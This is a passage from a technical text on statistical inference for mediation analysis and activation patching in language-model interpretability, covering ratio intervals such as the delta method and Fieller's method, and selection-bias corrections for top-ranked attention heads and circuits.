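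The mediation analysis divides this effect between two mediators. The first, the confidence shift, is the change in the model's highest probability for a real answer minus the change in its probability for abstaining, both relative to the same question without steering. The second, the policy shift, is the change in how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from two fitted logistic curves. They estimated the a-paths by regressing each mediator on steering strength, and the b-paths with a logistic regression of abstention on steering and both mediators.

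| Path | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to confidence shift (a) | 0.11 | Not given |
| Confidence shift to abstention (b) | −5.15 | Not given |
| Indirect effect through confidence shift | −0.55 | −0.65 to −0.47 |
| Indirect effect through policy shift | −0.22 | −0.24 to −0.19 |
| Direct effect | −0.32 | Not given |
| Total effect | −0.82 | −0.89 to −0.67 |

The effects are in log odds of abstaining per unit of steering strength. The two indirect effects and the direct effect add up to −1.09, not −0.82, because coefficients from logistic regressions with different predictors are not on exactly the same scale.

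Kumaran and colleagues computed intervals for the indirect effects using a percentile bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. They resampled whole questions, keeping all eight steering conditions for each. Using the Sobel formula instead would probably have made little difference. The bootstrap interval for the confidence shift corresponds to a standard error of about 0.046, so the estimate is 12 standard errors from zero. A Sobel interval with the same standard error would be −0.64 to −0.46.

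What the b-path measures is a more serious concern. The model chooses the option with the highest probability, so it abstains whenever abstaining is more probable than any real answer. The confidence shift is the change in the gap between those same probabilities. If abstaining leads by 0.10 without steering, a shift of 0.05 leaves the model abstaining and a shift of 0.15 makes it answer. In any single run, the unsteered gap and the confidence shift together determine the outcome. A strong b-path was therefore almost guaranteed, and it is not evidence that an earlier confidence signal caused the decision. (Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence measured before abstaining was an option predicts later abstention, and that result does not have this problem.)

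Comparing each question with its own unsteered run removes stable differences between questions, but steering can still affect questions differently. This could bias the product of a and b by confounding the b-path or by making a and b vary together across questions, and the bootstrap would reproduce either bias in every resample. The policy shift is also derived from curves that were fitted to the abstentions it is supposed to explain. Kumaran and colleagues list re-estimating the paths among the bootstrap steps, but not refitting the curves. If the curves stayed fixed, the interval of −0.24 to −0.19 is probably too narrow.

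The effect of steering on abstention does not depend on any of this, since the researchers set the steering themselves. To measure how much of that effect passes through a particular later head, a researcher could steer the model, restore the head's activation to its unsteered value, and record the change in the gap between answering and abstaining. Each question would give one patching effect at each steering strength. The researcher could then compute an ordinary confidence interval for the mean effect, with questions as the units, instead of multiplying path coefficients.

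## Intervals for normalised scores and proportions mediated

Researchers often divide a patching effect by the total effect, which is the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one. A normalised score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it changed the output as much as changing the whole prompt did. In the earlier four-run example, the total effect is 3.5, so the denoising effect of 1.0 gives a score of 0.29 and the noising effect of 0.4 gives 0.11. The regression counterpart is the proportion mediated, ab/(ab + c′), which was 40% in the exercise example.

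A proportion mediated can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, the known circuit in GPT-2 small scores 129% relative to all 144 heads, because patching the circuit alone lowers the logit difference more than patching all the heads does.

The delta method is appropriate in activation patching when the estimate is a ratio of two averages, because an ordinary interval for a mean does not apply to such a ratio.

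### The ratio of averages and the average of ratios

A researcher can divide the average patching effect by the average total effect, or compute a score for each prompt and average the scores. The results can be far apart, as three invented prompts show:

| Prompt | Patching effect | Total effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6.00 |
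| Average | 0.8 | 2.35 | 2.20 |

The ratio of the averages is 0.8/2.35 = 0.34, and the average of the scores is 2.20. If the third total effect were −0.05 instead of 0.05, the average score would drop to −1.80, while the ratio of the averages would rise only to 0.35.

The ratio of averages is the average of the scores weighted by each prompt's total effect, so the third prompt gets very little weight. If every prompt has a large total effect, the unweighted average is also a reasonable target, and the ordinary interval for a mean applies to it. The unweighted average is a different quantity, though. For two prompts with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 and total effects of 4 and 2, it is 0.30, while the ratio of averages is 0.23.

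A larger sample does not make the average score reliable when some denominators are close to zero. For normally distributed variables, the expected value of the individual ratio does not exist, so the average does not converge (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007, *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*). *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, found that almost all the example studies it examined had averaged individual ratios. In its simulations, intervals built this way became less accurate when the sample grew from 20 to 500. Trimming the extreme ratios made the estimate less variable but left it biased.

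### The delta method for a ratio

Let N be the true average patching effect, D the true average total effect and R = N/D. If the estimates of N and D miss by u and v, the error in the estimated ratio is exactly

(N + u)/(D + v) − N/D = (u − Rv)/(D + v)

The delta method replaces D + v in the denominator with D. What remains is a weighted sum of two errors, with variance

var(R) ≈ [var(N) − 2R·cov(N, D) + R²·var(D)] / D²

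Suppose the average patching effect is 0.9 (standard error 0.10), the average total effect is 3.0 (standard error 0.15), and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

1. R = 0.9/3.0 = 0.30
2. cov(N, D) = 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0075
3. The bracket is 0.0100 − 0.0045 + 0.0020 = 0.0075
4. SE = √0.0075/3.0 = 0.029
5. The 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.029, or 0.24 to 0.36.

Leaving out the covariance would raise the standard error to 0.037. The numerator and denominator almost always covary because they share a run. For example, the denoising effect and the total effect both subtract the corrupted run's logit difference.

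A researcher with the results for each prompt can get the delta-method standard error without calculating the covariance separately. The researcher subtracts R times the total effect from the patching effect for each prompt, then divides the standard error of the mean difference by D. If prompts share templates, the same calculation works with template averages.

For a product, the approximation fails when both paths are zero. For a ratio N/D, it can fail when the total effect D is near zero, because D + v may then be a small fraction of D or have the opposite sign. A patching effect N near zero does not make it fail, because the slope of N/D with respect to N is 1/D, which is never zero.

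The proportion mediated in a regression has both weaknesses, because its numerator is itself a product.

### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s, avoids dividing by an uncertain number. If r is the true ratio, then N − rD is zero. The method tests this for every possible value of r and keeps the values that the test does not reject:

|N − rD| ≤ 1.96 × √[var(N) − 2r·cov(N, D) + r²·var(D)]

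Here N and D are the estimates. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in r, so the limits have an exact formula. N − rD is a weighted sum of two averages, so it is normally distributed whenever they are jointly normal, even though their ratio is not. Von Luxburg and Franz prove geometrically that coverage is then exactly 95%, with a t multiplier in place of 1.96 when the variances are estimated from the same normal sample.

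In the table, the total effect shrinks while the ratio stays at 0.30 and the standard errors and correlation stay as above. The intervals are calculated from the two formulas.

| Average patching effect | Average total effect | Total effect in standard errors | Delta-method interval | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 20 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| 0.18 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.02 to 0.58 | −0.04 to 0.61 |
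| 0.12 | 0.40 | 2.7 | −0.13 to 0.73 | −0.37 to 0.89 |
| 0.075 | 0.25 | 1.7 | −0.38 to 0.98 | Every value |

In the second row, the patching effect is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, but the delta-method interval for the score excludes zero. Fieller's interval includes zero exactly when the patching effect is not significant.

In the last row, the total effect is not significant at the 5% level. The data are compatible with a denominator near zero of either sign, and therefore with every ratio. If the patching effect in that row were 0.50 instead of 0.075, Fieller's method would exclude ratios near zero and return two ranges, all values below −9.0 and all values above 0.98.

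Von Luxburg and Franz explain the three cases with a picture. They plot the two averages as a point, with the denominator on the horizontal axis, so the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. They draw an ellipse around the point to represent its uncertainty, then draw the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. The slopes of these two lines are the confidence limits. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, the lines between these two include a vertical one, whose slope is infinite. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin crosses it.

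Both papers cite proofs that a method must sometimes give unbounded intervals to guarantee its coverage. Any method that always gives finite limits, including the delta method and an ordinary bootstrap of the ratio, can have coverage arbitrarily far below its nominal level. Franz recalculated a published ratio whose denominator was only just significant. The upper limit was 498 with Fieller's method and below 10 with the others.

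Franz's rule of thumb is to accept the delta method when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. The second row of the table satisfies this rule, so an analyst who cares whether the interval includes zero should prefer Fieller's interval even when the rule holds. For skewed data, Franz recommends a bootstrap proposed by Hwang in 1995. It computes N − RD divided by its standard error on each resample and uses the percentiles of these values in Fieller's inequality.

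Readers of a published study often have only separate intervals for the two averages. They can get a crude interval for the ratio by dividing the limits of one by the limits of the other. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that two 95% intervals combined this way cover the ratio at least 90% of the time, whatever the correlation between the two averages. To guarantee 95%, the reader can use 97.5% intervals, which in the worked example give 0.20 to 0.42.

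### How many people the proportion mediated needs

A study can be large enough to estimate an indirect effect but too small to estimate its share of the total effect. Cheng and colleagues evaluated both quantities in simulations. The table shows interval coverage for a true proportion of 0.5 and a small total effect of 0.25, with a continuous mediator and outcome. The second column is calculated from their design.

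| People | Total effect in standard errors | Indirect effect, delta method | Proportion, delta method | Proportion, percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 93.2% | 89.1% | 97.0% |
| 500 | 2.7 | 94.0% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 94.4% | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.5 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% |

Coverage depends as much on the size of the total effect as on the number of people. When the total effect was 1 instead of 0.25, the delta-method interval covered the true proportion 97.5% of the time with 150 people and 95.6% with 500. Whether coverage is too high or too low also depends on the true proportion. With 150 people and a total effect of 0.25, coverage was 99.2% when the true proportion was 0.05 and 89.1% when it was 0.5.

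With the small total effect, the typical estimated variance of the proportion mediated was practically 0% of the empirical variance in samples of 150 and 500, and 44% in samples of 1,000. Coverage was still around 90%. A few simulated datasets dominated the empirical variance because their total effects were so close to zero that the proportion was enormous. A ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no finite variance to estimate, so coverage is a better way to judge the standard error.

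The bootstrap did well here, even though its limits are always finite. The proofs that such intervals can have very low coverage concern the worst case, in which the true ratio can be extremely large, whereas the largest true proportion in these simulations was 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the delta-method interval for the proportion mediated needs a sample of about 1,000 people when the outcome is continuous. For a binary outcome with a baseline rate of 3%, it needs at least 5,000 if the exposure multiplies the odds by 1.5 or more, and at least 20,000 if it multiplies them by 1.2. In some smaller samples with a binary outcome, the interval's coverage fell below 80%.

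The proportion mediated is much easier to estimate when the total effect is strong. In an analysis of 1,731 people from a trial in Eswatini, early access to HIV treatment cut the odds of dropping out of care by about three quarters (odds ratio 0.23). Keeping clinic appointments in the first six months accounted for 40.8% of the effect on the log-odds scale, with an interval of 27% to 54%.

Earlier work found similar sample size requirements. Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, cite a 1995 study by MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer as showing that, with a binary exposure, the proportion mediated needs about 500 people for unbiased estimates and standard errors. The ratio of the indirect to the direct effect, ab/c′, needs about 5,000.

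Their own simulations used 1,000 datasets for each combination of path strengths. For the proportion and for ab/c′, a larger sample did not reliably give a narrower bootstrap interval. In a model with two mediators, some intervals for the ratio of indirect to direct effect were more than 2,000 units wide. One reason is that the ratio has no finite value when its true denominator is zero. For instance, if b and c′ are both zero but a is not, the estimated proportion is one estimation error divided by another of similar size, and both shrink at the same rate as the sample grows.

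Miočević and colleagues recommend dividing the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome instead. That denominator is never close to zero in ordinary data, and in their simulations the intervals narrowed steadily as sample size grew. In activation patching, the equivalent is to report the effect in logits, or in standard deviations of the logit difference across prompts.

Few analysts seem to have followed the advice about sample size. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (2021), a review of published studies, found that over a third reported a proportion mediated, including 21 papers with fewer than 500 participants. The review advises against reporting the proportion when the sample has fewer than 500 participants, when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, or when the underlying effects are too small to matter.

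### Discarding resamples with a small denominator

The same problem can arise in patching studies when a bootstrap resample has a total effect near zero. Li and colleagues divide their ablation and patching scores by the size of the count effect, which is how far the symbol counts in the prompt shift the model's preference between two answers. To compute intervals for these scores, they keep only resamples in which the count effect is at least 0.01 logits in absolute value. They describe the resulting intervals as conditional on a contrast that is not weak.

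This condition changes what the 95% refers to. Suppose the estimated total effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, and the resampled values are roughly normal. The filter discards about 7% of the resamples, those with the most extreme ratios for a given numerator. It keeps the 2% in which the total effect is below −0.01, so the sign of the ratio can still flip. The remaining resamples produce finite limits, but the total effect is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so Fieller's interval would be unbounded. The limits are finite because the filter removed the resamples that would have shown how imprecisely the ratio is estimated.

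Franz describes a related problem with reporting a ratio only when Fieller's interval is bounded. The reported intervals can have arbitrarily low coverage, because the overall 95% also counts the unbounded intervals, some of which contain every value and therefore always contain the true ratio.

The filter is harmless when the denominator is large. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the count effect ranged from 0.24 to 3.18 logits across the four ordering rules, at least 24 times the threshold. The filter matters more in their scan of 1,024 combinations of answer words and ordering rules, where 64 combinations had a count effect below the threshold of 0.01. The same set of heads met their standard for strong removal and recovery in 6.0% of all combinations and in 6.4% of those above the threshold.

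For another score, a transfer ratio, they limit how many resamples the filter may remove. The ratio compares the effect of heads chosen on symbolic prompts with that of heads chosen on a natural-language task, after subtracting the effect of random heads from each. They report no interval if more than 5% of resamples have a count effect below 0.01 or a denominator of 0.05 or less. This limit is still loose for a 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% of resamples beyond each end. If the filter removed 4% of resamples, all with very large positive ratios, the 97.5th percentile of all resamples would be among the removed values.

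The model averages depend on a similar filter. For GPT-2, the average transfer ratio of 0.438 comes from the nine of 12 conditions that passed both thresholds, and three of those nine have no interval. This figure is the mean of the conditions' individual ratios rather than one average divided by another, and it describes only conditions in which the heads chosen for the task clearly outperformed random ones.

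Reporting the share of discarded resamples would let readers judge how much the condition matters. Li and colleagues also keep the unnormalised count effects, unfiltered. An interval for the effect in logits remains valid when the total effect is zero, and Fieller's method can then show whether the data constrain the ratio at all.

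## Intervals for components chosen because they scored highly

The interval for an average patching effect assumes that the researcher chose the head before measuring it. Most patching studies scan every head and report the largest effects. These heads rank highly partly because of their real effects and partly because the sampled prompts happened to inflate the estimates, so an ordinary interval computed on the same prompts tends to overstate their effects.

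### How much selection adds

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any average effect on a task, each head's 95% interval would exclude zero in 5% of samples, so a scan would wrongly identify about seven heads as important on average (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the estimates were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero in 99.9% of scans, and the largest effect would on average be about 2.9 standard errors from zero. The ordinary interval for that head would almost never contain its true effect. Estimates for different heads share prompts and may be correlated, which could change the 99.9% and 2.9 figures but not the expected seven.

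The bias is smaller when the true effects are far apart. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study experiments that compare several treatments so that a manager can adopt the best performer. The larger of two noisy estimates is on average at least as large as the larger true value. For two heads with independent and equally precise estimates, the normal distribution gives the average overstatement of the winner's own effect, in standard errors, as

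√2 · φ(Δ/√2)

where Δ is the true gap between the heads in standard errors and φ is the normal density. The overstatement is 0.56 standard errors if the heads are equal, 0.06 if the gap is three standard errors, and 0.001 if it is five.

In the GPT-2 measurements described earlier, the copying head L9H9 had a denoising effect of 2.575, and the second-ranked head had an effect of 1.085. With 1,000 prompt pairs, that gap is about 40 times L9H9's standard error, so L9H9 did not rank first by chance. Selection matters more in small samples and further down the ranking, where a cut-off after the 20th head may separate two nearly equal effects.

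Reporting only significant heads also inflates estimates. If a head's true effect equals one standard error, its interval excludes zero in about 17% of samples, and in those samples the estimate averages nearly 2.5 times the true effect.

### Separate prompts for selection and estimation

The simplest remedy is to select heads on one set of prompts and compute their intervals on another. A head's lucky score on the first set does not affect its estimate on the second, so the ordinary interval is valid again. A noising scan of 144 heads takes 146 passes per prompt pair, and measuring five chosen heads takes seven, so a second set of the same size adds only about 5% to the computing.

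Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used this design but set each head's output to zero (ablation) instead of patching it. Huang tested GPT-2 small on completing a repeated sequence of four words, ranked all 144 heads on 100 prompts, and measured the top five on 100 others. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, with an interval of 0.353 to 0.474. The average for random sets of five heads was 0.029. The rankings from the two sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.974, so selection probably added little bias in this case.

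Testing on new prompts does not correct an error that affects every prompt. Huang also tested a plausible coding mistake that zeroes a slice of the attention layer's combined output instead of one head. None of the correct top five heads ranked in the top five under this faulty method, yet such a ranking could replicate well on new prompts. Replication also does not show that a head is specific to the task. The evidence that Huang's five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic weakened from p = 0.078 to p = 0.274 in a larger rerun.

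If a claim extends to new names and sentence templates, the second set should contain new ones. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied an early stage of training at which Pythia language models wrongly prefer the repeated name ("John" in the earlier example). They screened every head on one set of prompts and kept those whose replacement improved the answer, which left 21 of 144 in the official 160-million-parameter model. They ranked these heads on another set, then fixed the list. Finally, they divided the remaining names and templates into two groups, using one to calculate replacement activations and the other to measure the effect.

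Replacing all 21 heads together raised the logit difference by 0.804, with an interval of 0.529 to 1.132 that allows for shared templates. The first screen used only the direction of each change, so some of the heads may have no effect, and the group result doesn't show which ones.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the inflation in networks that analyse brain recordings by choosing each network's best layer once on the test data and once on separate validation data. Across 36 comparisons, using separate data lowered the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine of them, an intermediate layer that had appeared to beat the network's output turned out to be worse.

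To reduce computation, a researcher can scan with attribution patching and reserve exact patching for the second set. The scan's scores need not be accurate, but any head the scan misses won't be tested on the second set. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. Agreement was weaker in Pythia-410M, where the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.35.

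When prompts are scarce, the researcher can use cross-fitting, which means selecting heads on each half of the data, estimating their effects on the other half and averaging the two results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting removed bias best when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. If the selected heads differ between the halves, the average describes the selection procedure rather than any particular head.

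### Correcting for the number of tests

A researcher who has to use the same prompts to choose heads and to compute their intervals can widen the intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of intervals. For 144 heads this gives 0.05/144 = 0.00035, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.58. If each interval is accurate at this stricter level, all 144 contain their true values in at least 95% of samples, so the guarantee covers whichever head the researcher reports.

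The corrected intervals are 83% wider, and restoring the original width would take about 3.3 times as many prompts. For L9H9's noising effect of 0.294, the interval widens from 0.26–0.33 to 0.23–0.36. The multiplier rises slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 4.56 for 10,000 connections. But multipliers this large depend on the far tails of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable for skewed effects. The correction also doesn't change the estimate, so the reported effect of a top-ranked head is still too large on average.

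The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the 144 p-values is at most 0.05k/144, and declares the k smallest significant. If 20 heads pass, the cut-off is 0.0069 instead of 0.00035. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the procedure to 18 results from six models and three kinds of intervention. Fourteen remain significant, including all six from activation patching.

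Ordinary 95% intervals for the heads that pass are still too narrow. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed raising the confidence level as the selected fraction gets smaller. With 20 of 144 heads selected, the level is 1 − 0.05 × 20/144 = 99.3%, and the standard error is multiplied by 2.70 instead of 1.96.

Few heads in a real network are likely to have an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts almost all of them would differ significantly from zero. A more useful rule may be to keep only heads whose corrected interval lies entirely beyond some minimum effect, such as 0.1 logits.

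#### Early tests of whole circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops formal tests for circuits and applies them to six from the literature. Two are synthetic circuits that researchers built into networks, and four are circuits that researchers discovered in trained models. The three strictest tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retains any information about the task without the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections.

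Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the second and third, and one for completing computer documentation passed only the third. The GPT-2 circuits for identifying indirect objects and for predicting later years passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-years circuit, with little loss of faithfulness to the full model.

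One study of circuits used a Bonferroni correction when testing many connections for redundancy. A significant result there means that a connection is unnecessary, so the correction makes it easier for a circuit to pass. The tests also take the circuit as given and do not measure how different it might have been if researchers had searched for it on other prompts.

### Rerunning the selection inside each bootstrap sample

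A bootstrap can estimate the selection bias if every resample repeats the selection. For a scan of 144 heads, the steps are:

1. Draw prompts with replacement and recompute all 144 average effects.
2. Find the head with the largest average in this resample.
3. Subtract that head's average in the original sample from its average in the resample.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The mean difference estimates the selection bias.
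5. Subtract the estimated bias from the original winner's effect and shift its interval by the same amount.

Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, tested this approach on medical scores that predict survival from a patient's other illnesses. Researchers often try several versions of such a score and report the best. The standard bootstrap correction treats the best version as if it were the only one tried, and its coverage fell from 94% with one version to 70% with 100. Repeating the selection kept coverage near 92%. A larger study would not fix the standard method when the versions are about equally good, because the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

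The subtraction in step 5 is essential. If all 144 heads had a true average of zero, the highest estimate would be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Resampling adds more noise, so the highest average in a resample would be about 3.7 standard errors above zero. Without the subtraction, repeating the selection and taking percentiles of the highest averages would give an interval even further from the true value.

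Even with the subtraction, the bootstrap removes only part of the bias when heads are tied. In this example, assuming independent normal estimates, it estimates a bias of about 1.9 standard errors, or 71% of the true bias. The true effects are equal, but the resamples start from averages that noise has already separated, so the heads look further apart than they are. Karim warns about the ordinary bootstrap at exact ties, as do Berman and colleagues.

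#### An estimate above its own interval

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) scores how well a model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests. The method computes a direction from the prompts, then uses the layer where the two groups are furthest apart along it. For one Llama model, 16 prompt pairs gave a score of 8.37, which is above its bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

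Messenger attributes this to choosing the direction that maximises separation in the sample, and recommends reporting the lower limit instead of the score. Selection may not fully explain it, because two low-scoring models had estimates below their intervals (for example, 0.69 with an interval of 0.76 to 2.70). With only 16 pairs, the score may be too unstable for a percentile interval.

#### A permutation test that repeats the selection

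*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of whether a language model's activations reveal which entities it knows, reports the result from the best-scoring layer. To estimate how high the best layer would score by chance, the study shuffles the labels 10,000 times and selects the best layer again after each shuffle.

A patching study could do something similar by reversing the signs of all 144 effects on randomly chosen prompts and recording the largest absolute t-value. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these values would replace the Bonferroni critical value of 3.58, and it would usually be lower if the heads' effects were strongly correlated. The test assumes that if a head has no average effect, its effects on individual prompts are symmetric around zero.

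### Circuits that change between samples

Selecting a circuit involves many of these choices at once, because each connection is either included or left out. Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap resamples for GPT-2 small and two Llama models, with three tasks. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

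The average index was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have to share about 14 to score this high. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would require them to share about 18.

They trace the instability to the spread of scores across prompts, which, as noted earlier, is often near half the mean for exact effects and above the mean for gradient approximations. A wide spread does not rule out a precise average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the number of independent prompts needed for an interval of ±10% is

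(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.10)² ≈ 96

If the standard deviation equals the mean, the number is about 384. With 1,000 independent prompts, the margins would be about 3% and 6%.

Circuits can still change when the averages are this precise, because a small difference determines which connections are selected. Suppose two connections have true averages of 0.050 and 0.048, with standard deviations half as large, and each average is estimated independently from 96 prompts. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 10%, but the weaker connection ranks higher in about 29% of samples. Researchers can show this instability by reporting an interval for each connection and the share of resamples in which the search selects it.

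The 0.561 figure may overstate how much circuits would change with new prompts. The average index was 0.790 when Méloux and colleagues used new datasets instead of resamples, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But new datasets also contain sampling noise, and a bootstrap resample is supposed to imitate a new dataset, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is hard to explain. The circuit searches also used gradient approximations, so the results don't show how stable circuits based on exact patching would be.

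The choice of method can affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of sample does. For one Llama model and the task of completing a later year, changing the search settings produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the median circuit was only 0.086. An interval based on resampled prompts does not account for variation due to the search settings.

### Scans of thousands of possible mediators

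Geneticists face the same selection problem on a larger scale, and the Sobel test adds a second problem. Du and colleagues tested 228,088 sites in the genome, in 963 people, for places where DNA methylation, a chemical modification, might mediate the effect of education on long-term blood sugar. The Bonferroni threshold was p = 2.19 × 10⁻⁷, or a z-value of about 5.2. They estimated that both paths were zero at 87% of sites and that exactly one was zero at another 8%.

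The Sobel test has almost no power at this threshold. If both true paths at a site were six standard errors from zero, the joint significance test would detect mediation in about 63% of samples and the Sobel test in about 2%, assuming independent normal estimates. When both paths are zero, Sobel's z has a variance of only 1/4, so the test's false positive rate is far below the nominal rate.

#### Composite-null corrections

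"No mediation" is a composite null hypothesis, since it is true if a is zero, if b is zero or if both are. A single study can't reliably tell these cases apart, but a scan of thousands of sites can estimate how common each one is. A method called HDMT uses those shares to correct the joint test. If p is the larger of a site's two path p-values, the corrected p-value is

(share with one zero path) × p + (share with two zero paths) × p²

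The square appears because the probability that two independent p-values are both below p is p². With the shares above, a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.084 × 0.001 + 0.872 × 0.000001 = 0.000085.

Du and colleagues apply the same idea to Sobel's statistic and compare this corrected Sobel test and HDMT with four other methods, including the ordinary Sobel and joint significance tests. In their simulations, HDMT was the only corrected method that kept false positives at the nominal rate when many candidates had one non-zero path. In the methylation data, HDMT found two sites and the corrected Sobel test found none. The ordinary Sobel test could not have found any either, because its p-values are larger than those of the corrected test.

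Sobel's statistic can still rank candidates well. When Du and colleagues set each method's cut-off so that 5% of its discoveries were false, the Sobel test was among the most powerful methods in most simulations with few real mediators. This calibration is possible only in a simulation, where the true mediators are known.

HDMT's corrected p-value is accurate for the scan as a whole, but not for every site. With the shares above and a 5% threshold, a site with one zero path and one very strong path would give a false positive about 20% of the time, compared with about 4% for a site with two zero paths. Zhang's adjustment, described earlier, is for one or a few mediators, and Zhang warns against applying it directly to high-dimensional scans.

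The two sites selected with HDMT have estimated indirect effects of 0.018 and 0.017, with bootstrap intervals of 0.009 to 0.029 and 0.009 to 0.028. Those intervals were calculated from the same 963 people's data as the search through 228,088 sites, so they probably overstate the effects.

#### Why patching effects do not need these corrections

An average patching effect is a single mean, so its null hypothesis is just that this mean is zero. In large samples, the researcher can therefore apply Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg to the ordinary p-values. If the researcher instead estimated an a-path and a b-path for every head and multiplied them, the null would again be composite, and the estimates would be subject to the confounding that patching avoids.
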